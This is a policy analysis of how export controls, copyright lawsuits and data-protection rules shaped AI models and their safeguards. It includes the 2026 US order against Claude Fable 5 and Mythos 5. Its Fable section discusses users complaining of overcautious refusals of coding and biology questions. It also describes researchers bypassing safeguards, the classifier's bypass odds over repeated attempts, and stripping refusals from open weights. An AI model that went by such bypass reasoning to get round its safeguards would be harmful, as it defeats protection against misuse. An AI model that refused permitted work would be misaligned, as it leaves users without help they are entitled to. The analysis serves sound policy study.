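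No direct measurements isolate the effect of the chips, though they would be better than this sort of inference. Nobody has trained the same model with and without the restrictions and compared what the two versions refuse. DeepSeek's reports concentrate on knowledge, reasoning, coding and cost, and the table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* lists no section on safety. The routing cap did affect the weights, but there is no known reason why routing a token to four servers instead of five would make a model more honest or easier to misuse. China's content rules are a much more obvious source of DeepSeek's best-known refusals, which concern Chinese politics.

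Chips more plausibly affect alignment outcomes through the cost of running a model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer graphics card, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second, because each token uses so few of the weights. Since DeepSeek publishes those weights, someone with such a server can use the model without any classifier that DeepSeek runs on its own service, and can try to train the refusals away. A design that makes a model cheap to run therefore makes its safeguards easier to escape once the weights are public. The export controls would have had an unintended effect on misuse if they had produced that design, but the feature that matters most here, the mixture of experts, is older than the controls, and the H800's slow links made it harder to use.

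## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department applied the export law behind the chip controls to both models. This was the first known US use of export powers against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide and later brought Fable 5 back with a new safety classifier.

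### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped to test Fable before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

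Outside researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane.

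Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests come through sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that other companies have built on its models, so Anthropic may see only that a customer's software sent a request, not who is using the software. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the order was about foreigners.

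Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. The government could name every organisation that would use Mythos, which it couldn't do for a public product like Fable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was back the next day.

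### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has the same underlying abilities, but its safeguards are meant to keep the public from reaching the dangerous ones. These safeguards include trained refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic also analyses past use for signs of abuse. It required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable partly to investigate jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the safeguards.

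The classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This catches some harmful requests that look innocent, and it means that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers only reaches something that was probably safe. Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It says the bypass that led to the order worked only on requests within this margin and exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

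Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The company reports that the classifier does so in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice, and the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to catch more misuse without blocking more ordinary work. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100 and blocks any request that reaches a threshold. The developer receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of which are attempts at misuse.

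| Threshold | Misuse blocked | Misuse missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 (1%) |
| 60 | 98 | 2 | 39,996 (4%) |
| 40 | 99 | 1 | 119,988 (12%) |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 stops eight more attempts at misuse and blocks 29,997 more harmless requests, or about 3,750 for each attempt stopped. Lowering it further to 40 stops only one more attempt and blocks almost 80,000 more harmless requests. Even at the loosest setting, fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are misuse, because misuse is so rare.

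Whether 3,750 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm the missed request could do. Accepting them would be easily justified to prevent an attack on a power grid, but ridiculous to hide a bug that any free tool can find. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also makes each false alarm less harmful, since the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

A developer can partly escape the trade-off by training a better classifier, one that gives higher scores to the requests it should catch without raising the scores of others. Anthropic trained a new classifier rather than just lowering a threshold, but the extra false alarms show that the new classifier could not cleanly separate the reported technique from ordinary programming.

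The 99% figure measures only how well the classifier blocks one known technique, which it was built to recognise, and not how well it would block new ones. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic watches for suspicious patterns of use. It also reports that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

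Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more and censored basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* on the DeepLearning.AI website. The coding complaints match what Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints are harder to connect to the order, because Fable had restricted biology since its launch and the new classifier was meant for cybersecurity.

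It is unclear how much misuse the change prevented. Anthropic had found in tests that Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results in the researchers' report. If Opus 4.8 responds to a blocked request as it did in those tests, the user gets much the same help from a different model. The new classifier would then have made Fable more resistant to a particular bypass without much reducing people's ability to do what the bypass allowed.

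### The case for the order and the case against it

In his letter, Lutnick raised the concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, but he gave no evidence for it. That may explain why Reuters reported a security rationale while Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

There is a better argument for the order than the one in the letter. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so any failure of Fable's safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one, and on 12 June officials could not be sure how far the failure went. A foreign intelligence service would also have gained from a complete failure, because the best American models had abilities that nobody could simply download. In July the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot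 AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed the most severe kind of exploit in 41 tests, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the comparison, averaged 20.

However, the researchers' report did not show that anyone had reached those abilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could match Fable on the report's most serious result. It makes little sense to withdraw an American product to keep Chinese intelligence from doing something that a Chinese model can already do. Anthropic badly wanted its product back on sale, so its word alone would not settle the matter, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its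 position.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new versions of the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the department's own specialists agreed with the company about the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act. A short suspension while officials checked the report would be easier to defend than one of eighteen days.

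Critics also objected that no settled procedure existed. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether he had followed the notice process in the statute, whether his department had compared Fable with other models, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions.

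The legal basis was uncertain too. A January 2025 rule had put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. But a customer in Canada who uses Fable receives its answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software of this kind was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

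### Whether the order specified the fix

Lutnick's order of 12 June directly cut off access to the models for the people it specified. On 26 June, he listed organisations that could regain access to Mythos. Access falls under the rules on use, so this is a counterexample to the broad claim that politics works only indirectly. Americans lost access indirectly, because Anthropic chose a complete shutdown as the only way it could comply.

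The new classifier is harder to attribute to the order. The 12 June letter demanded a licence application, and no reported part of it mentions a classifier, a success rate or any other technical change. Six days later, members of Congress were still asking what Anthropic would have to do to end the restrictions. This evidence suggests that the order put pressure on Anthropic, but that Anthropic itself chose the classifier as a response.

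But the negotiations may have been more specific than the letter. Anthropic says it trained the classifier while working closely with the government. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of them mentions the classifier, and Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. If an official told Anthropic that Fable could return once it blocked the reported technique, the new blocking behaviour would be a direct effect of that demand, even though Anthropic chose the method. The public documents don't show whether this happened.

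Anthropic would probably have patched the known bypass eventually without a cabinet secretary telling it to. It had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and it expected people to find jailbreaks and planned to keep updating its classifiers.

The order probably brought the fix forward and made it stricter than Anthropic would have chosen. The company considered the bypass minor, stood by its existing defences, and had heard from many users that Fable already blocked too much. Without the order, those complaints would have been a reason to shrink the margin. Instead, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to stop something it regarded as routine defensive work. A company rarely makes its main product more annoying over a finding it calls minor, but here the whole product was at stake. A private warning might have achieved the same result, and the members of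 Congress asked whether officials had tried that first.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it now promises the government earlier and broader access to the models and their safeguards, and it will assign engineers to help the evaluators. It will also share significant jailbreaks quickly, let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this would probably have happened without the export order, since the executive order of 2 June provided for up to 30 days of government access before a release. OpenAI faced no export order, but at the government's request it limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners on the same day that Mythos returned.

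Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that prompted the order would presumably score low on the first two measures. An agreed scale would give officials a better basis for deciding when to act, but the 30 June letter doesn't require them to use one. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for reimposing them, and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

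Anthropic announced a change to the safeguards around Fable but none to the underlying model, so this case does not contradict the narrower claim about a model's dispositions.

### China's two-trillion-parameter threshold

Reuters reported that by early July Beijing was considering controls on Chinese models, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the idea to the US order. On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a proposal. Press accounts are only partly accurate in describing it as a limit on exporting models with more than two trillion parameters (weights).

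The announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), includes a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, with public comment open until 15 November. It also includes a rule that took effect immediately and is much less strict than a ban. Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, stating the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The rule applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The main text gives no parameter count and leaves the technical scope to an annex. The two-trillion figure appears in *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis by the investment commentators Dolphin Research, published by Huxiu.

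The proposal covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore keep a model on its own servers and answer foreigners' requests. Lutnick's approach was nearly the reverse, since Anthropic needed a licence for exactly this kind of access. The ministries also exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

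Moonshot sells Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, through Amazon's cloud service, where another company hosts the model and Moonshot takes a share of the revenue. According to Huxiu's analysis, the rule covers these sales. But Moonshot had released K3 as an open model months before the announcement, so the exclusion for public technology might apply. That may depend on whether the ministries treat a commercial hosting agreement as a separate export.

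No developer is known to have made a model smaller because of the rule. Most released Chinese models have fewer than one trillion parameters, so the threshold would not affect them. Huxiu reports that more models of three trillion and above are in development, which suggests that developers are not trying to stay under the limit, although they would have planned those models well before October.

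The documented effect on distribution has also been limited to paperwork so far. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing, as Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reported. MiniMax evidently thought that publishing new weights required registration, despite the exclusion for technology already in the public domain. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also received clearance, and that an account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that AI companies could carry on selling as usual. Huxiu's analysts expect the rule to limit hosting by foreign cloud companies.

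If the ministries adopt the threshold and enforce it strictly, the rule could indirectly lead a developer to limit its models to just under two trillion parameters or keep its largest models on its own servers. The second response could matter more for misuse, because the developer's classifiers would stay in place.

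## Copyright lawsuits and how developers obtain training data

Developers have to copy books and articles to train models on them, and copyright holders have sued many developers over those copies. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three writers brought in August 2024, for $1.5 billion. The case also produced a fairly detailed record of how Anthropic got its books, which helps show whether the lawsuit changed the company's behaviour.

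### From pirate libraries to bought books

Anthropic first obtained books by pirating them. Judge William Alsup's 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) recounts that co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, in January or February 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

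As Anthropic trained more models, it concluded that using books was the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, because customers wanted Claude to write well. But the company also became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated copies "for legal reasons", though it kept the files.

In February 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring, Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. A proposal to scanning companies, quoted by Lit Hub, was to convert 500,000 to two million books in six months. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of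 books, according to a Washington Post report that Price (2026) excerpts in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan*.

The authors sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024, six months after it hired Turvey. Alsup's ruling doesn't date the first purchase, so much of the buying may have come after the suit. But the plan, the hire and the approach to publishers all came before the suit, so *Bartz* did not cause Anthropic to start looking for lawful copies, though it could have made the company buy faster. Alsup later noted that buying a book Anthropic had already pirated would not excuse the piracy but might affect the damages.

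Copyright law itself is a much more likely cause. Employees gave legal reasons for their doubts, and by early 2024 authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic probably had a second motive, since Euronews (2026) reports that executives wanted books older than those available online. A company that needed more text might have bought such books without any legal worry. The law's effect was also indirect, because no court told Anthropic to buy books. The company chose a response to legal risk that was cheaper and simpler than negotiating licences.

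### The June 2025 ruling

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Anthropic argued that it had copied books only to train models. Judge Alsup disagreed and assessed three sets of copies separately.

| Factor | Copies used in training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
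|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup considered training highly "transformative", meaning that it used the books for something very different from their original purpose. The authors objected that Anthropic's models had memorised their work. He accepted this for the sake of argument but compared it to a person who reads and memorises the classics and then writes in a blend of their styles. The authors had a better argument that the copying was unnecessary, since Anthropic could have used other books or none at all, though it would then have had to pay more for staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples and extra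 computing. Alsup accepted this too, but held that the law required only that the copying be reasonably necessary.

Scanning was lawful for the narrower reason that Anthropic had bought each printed copy, destroyed it and kept one digital copy in its place, so the number of copies didn't increase.

Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had planned to keep the files forever, including books it had decided never to use in training, so training could not justify the whole collection. Alsup also doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the file and deleted it immediately, but he did not decide that question.

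Under this reasoning, a developer can train on a book without the author's permission as long as it has a lawful copy, which can be second-hand. Tens of millions of dollars for millions of books works out to very roughly $10 each. Other judges don't have to follow Alsup, but his ruling gave developers a fairly clear and cheap way to get books.

### What the settlement required

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. The final list of works included 482,460 titles. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million in statutory damages at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and more than $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. The two sides settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per title before fees and costs.

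The list is much shorter than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Many files were duplicates (the collections held five copies of one of Andrea Bartz's novels), and the class included only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the titles by April, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed. The first payments were nevertheless planned for late November, at about 70% of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

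Besides payment, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the original files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify the deletion in writing. The agreement exempts files that Anthropic has another legal duty to preserve, which could delay the deletion while other lawsuits continue. Anthropic may keep its scans of printed books and everything copied from them.

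None of these terms mentions a trained model. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of both collections. The statement and the finding can both be true if those models were internal. The statement doesn't cover Books3, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Alsup had criticised Anthropic for resisting disclosure of which books it had used and for taking back a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training data.

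Even if the statement were wrong, deleting the files would not change a released model, because a finished model no longer needs the books. However, Alsup assumed that trained models contain compressed copies of the works they learned from. If they do, an internal model trained on LibGen might contain "copies that originate from the torrented copies". The agreement doesn't address this, and nothing in the approval order suggests that anyone raised it.

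One author wanted Anthropic to delete its models, another wanted Claude's answers to credit their sources, and a third wanted the company to stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. An order to credit sources would have directly affected an alignment outcome, because it would have specified a behaviour. The order to destroy files also had a direct effect, but on what Anthropic stores rather than on how Claude responds.

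Anthropic still faces legal pressure after the settlement, which covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives no licence for future training. Authors also kept the right to sue over anything Claude writes.

### The cases against Meta and OpenAI

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He considered the training so transformative that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks such cases.

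The two judges disagreed about what counts as harm. The writers who sued in *Bartz* feared that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria rejected that comparison because a single company can use a model to produce far more text than pupils could. He thought authors could win future cases if they showed that AI-generated books diluted the market for their own. Under Alsup's approach, a developer can solve its legal problem by buying a copy of a book. If Chhabria's theory prevailed, a lawful copy would not be enough, and developers might have to license some kinds of books or leave them out of their training data.

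Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors have asked for permission to appeal. The issue still before Chhabria is Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others. Meta argues that any uploading was part of a fair use because torrents were the more efficient and reliable way to get the data, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the pirate libraries and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of such data that no longer exist, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). None of these disputes over how Meta obtained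 the files is known to have changed a Llama model.

By early November 2026, the court had not ruled on fair use in the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the New York Times and other publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. The US government supports OpenAI and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judiciary is therefore considering limits on training data that the executive branch opposes.

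The publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles while answering a question. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes their argument that neither training nor retrieval is fair use. A ruling against retrieval could affect users sooner than one against training, because OpenAI could block a publisher's articles from ChatGPT's search results without retraining a model.

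### Filters against reproducing protected text

Copyright has affected deployed systems most clearly through their filters. Anthropic put software between Claude's users and the model to check both requests and answers. According to Judge Alsup's ruling, this software kept infringing text from reaching users, and the authors suing Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. Anthropic's models had memorised "A LOT, like A LOT", according to an internal company document. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text. Developers who want to rely on his reasoning therefore have a strong incentive to filter.

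A filter changes what users see but leaves the memorised text in the weights, and a developer that publishes weights cannot make downloaders keep the filter. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in such models. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B would do so at least half the time for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The models had memorised far less of most other books, and the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* could extract very little of their own work from Llama.

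In an October 2026 filing, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million ChatGPT chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and the result depends on what the expert counted as verbatim. The figure also describes the whole system in ordinary use, not how much the model has memorised or how much a determined user could extract.

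A court has required guardrails in at least one case. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails against this and apply them to new models. Because the order requires a specific safeguard, it is a direct effect under the broad definition of an alignment outcome. However, Anthropic already had the guardrails, so the order mainly prevented the company from weakening them. The lawsuit itself may have led Anthropic to strengthen them earlier, but that would be an indirect effect.

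In November 2025, in a suit over the lyrics of nine songs, a German court, the Munich Regional Court, held that lyrics memorised in the weights of OpenAI's models were themselves copies. If higher courts agreed, copyright holders could challenge a model's weights as well as its answers. Developers would then have a reason to prevent memorisation during training, because filtering the answers would no longer be enough.

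### Websites that block AI crawlers

Most training text comes from the web, where copyright holders can object to its collection without suing. Developers collect pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. The file works only if a crawler's operator respects it, because it doesn't block access.

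In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large collections of training text. In about a year, sites had put more than 5% of the text in C4 off limits to AI crawlers, and over 28% of the text from its largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which programs cannot easily read, restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

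These percentages describe what site owners requested, not what developers lost. A company that had already collected a page could keep its copy, and some crawlers ignore robots.txt. The restrictions mostly affect new text and new developers. They came before the 2025 rulings, so they can't be a response to them. More likely triggers were the release of ChatGPT and then, in August 2023, OpenAI's instructions for blocking its crawler. Lawsuits may have encouraged site owners to object, but the study could not separate that effect from owners simply not wanting to give text away.

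### Licences and the EU code of practice

Some copyright holders sell access instead. OpenAI signed a licence with News Corp in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Later that year, HarperCollins offered authors a three-year licence that paid $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. That is far more than a used copy costs, but the developer also gets permission, clean text and less risk of a lawsuit. News licences often let a chatbot display current articles too, so their price covers more than training.

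The rulings may have given developers less reason to pay for training licences. Alsup and Chhabria both held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market for such licences, though Alsup assumed one could develop. Developers still have reasons to buy them, because an appeals court might rule the other way and a fair-use ruling doesn't give developers access to text behind a paywall.

In the European Union, copyright holders can reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. The copyright chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how to comply. Developers who sign it promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, will not get around paywalls, and will skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent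 infringers. They also promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against infringing output. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

The code is voluntary, but unlike the *Bartz* settlement, it specifies technical measures. The promise about output directly calls for a safeguard and leaves the method to the developer. However, it is hard to identify a change that this promise caused, because Anthropic already had output filters when the code appeared. The promise to avoid pirate sites covers only web crawling, whereas Anthropic and Meta downloaded their pirated books in bulk through torrents.

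### Training only on permitted text

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that modest models could be only slightly worse, with some exceptions, if developers had to stop using text without permission.

Fan, Sabolčec, Ansaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how respecting robots.txt affects model performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text, with and without the sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. This is plausible, since many websites repeat common facts but far fewer contain the details of a medical study.

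For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or openly licensed. It came from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents and computer code. They used only this kind of text to train two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. Comma was relatively good at coding but weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because people seldom publish casual writing under an open licence.

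The comparison with Llama is informative but doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because Meta also used different methods. Comma performed worse than newer models trained on many times more tokens, so the main difficulty for a frontier developer may be the amount of permitted text rather than its quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 400 times as many as Comma, so Comma's results provide little evidence about whether permitted text would suffice for a model of that size.

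Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with up to 70 billion weights, shows that the approach can go beyond small experiments. The developers applied current robots.txt requests to web pages collected years earlier, so if a site opted out in 2025, its older pages were also excluded from the training data. They also changed the training method so that the model learned from only some of the tokens in each passage, which makes it harder to memorise the passage word for word. This change affected the weights themselves, not just a filter. The influence of copyright law was still indirect, because the developers chose how to comply.

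### Whether the text changed along with its source

The lawsuits changed where developers get text and what they pay for it, but arguably not what the models learn. *Bartz* provides a small test of this. The authors sued over nine books. Anthropic's pirated collections contained six of them, and its scanned collection contained all nine. Switching to lawful copies therefore didn't remove these authors' work from Anthropic's library and, if anything, gave the company more of it.

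Nine books are not a representative sample of millions, and Anthropic used only part of its scanned library in training. Printed books may also differ from pirated ones in age, subject or quality, especially if the company was looking for titles that were not online. But the objection holds up well for *Bartz*, because a model learns much the same thing from a novel whether the file came from LibGen or a scanner. Alsup's ruling makes this outcome more likely, because it allows developers to replace a pirated book with a bought copy.

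The objection is weaker for websites that block crawlers, because a developer who respects the block cannot buy a second-hand copy of the page. The available text therefore changes, and Fan and colleagues found a measurable loss in biomedicine. Output filters are another exception, because they change what users receive even if the training text stays the same.

No known study links the move from pirated to lawful books to any change in how a model behaves, such as what it refuses or how honest it is. The experiments on permitted text mostly measured knowledge and skill. Anthropic would be in the best position to study the effect on behavior. According to Alsup's ruling, the company tested how subsets of pirated and scanned books affected training, but the ruling doesn't include the results.

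Larger changes in training data could affect a model's behaviour, since developers can filter data to keep dangerous knowledge out. Copyright restrictions remove text based on who owns it, not how dangerous it is, but they could also remove some dangerous knowledge. If publishers withheld specialised biology papers, for example, a model might be slightly less useful to someone planning an attack, and also less useful to a doctor. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a frontier model, and a developer who wanted the papers could still pay for them.

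## Italy's ChatGPT ban and the use of personal data

The text that developers collect from the web contains a lot of information about people, most of whom hold no copyright in it and were never asked for permission to use it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, regardless of who wrote it. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy (the Garante), used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. People in Italy lost access to the service for four weeks.

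### Rights written for databases

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is public. A company needs one of six lawful bases before it uses such data, and three are relevant here. Consent is impractical for a developer collecting billions of web pages, and a contract cannot cover people who never signed up for the developer's service. The remaining option is "legitimate interests", for which a company must show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest.

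If a company relies on legitimate interests, people have the right to object, and it must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can also demand erasure in certain cases, for example after a successful objection. Under the accuracy principle, a company must take every reasonable step to correct or delete false data promptly. These duties are fairly easy to meet with a database, where an employee can find a person's record and change it, but a language model doesn't store information in separate records.

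The GDPR also determines which data protection authority is in charge. A company with no office in the EU answers to the authority of every EU country where it operates. Once it has a main office in one of those countries, that country's authority takes the lead, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023.

### Nine demands and OpenAI's answers

The Garante began investigating after a bug on 20 March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante soon widened its inquiry to how OpenAI had trained the models, whether ChatGPT produced false information about people, and why OpenAI did not check users' ages.

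The order forbade the processing of personal data through ChatGPT, not ChatGPT itself, as the law firm Clifford Chance (2023) pointed out. But a chatbot can hardly avoid processing personal data when it has to process whatever its users type. According to The Decoder (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and withdrew the service. Anthropic did much the same in 2026, when it switched off two models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest.

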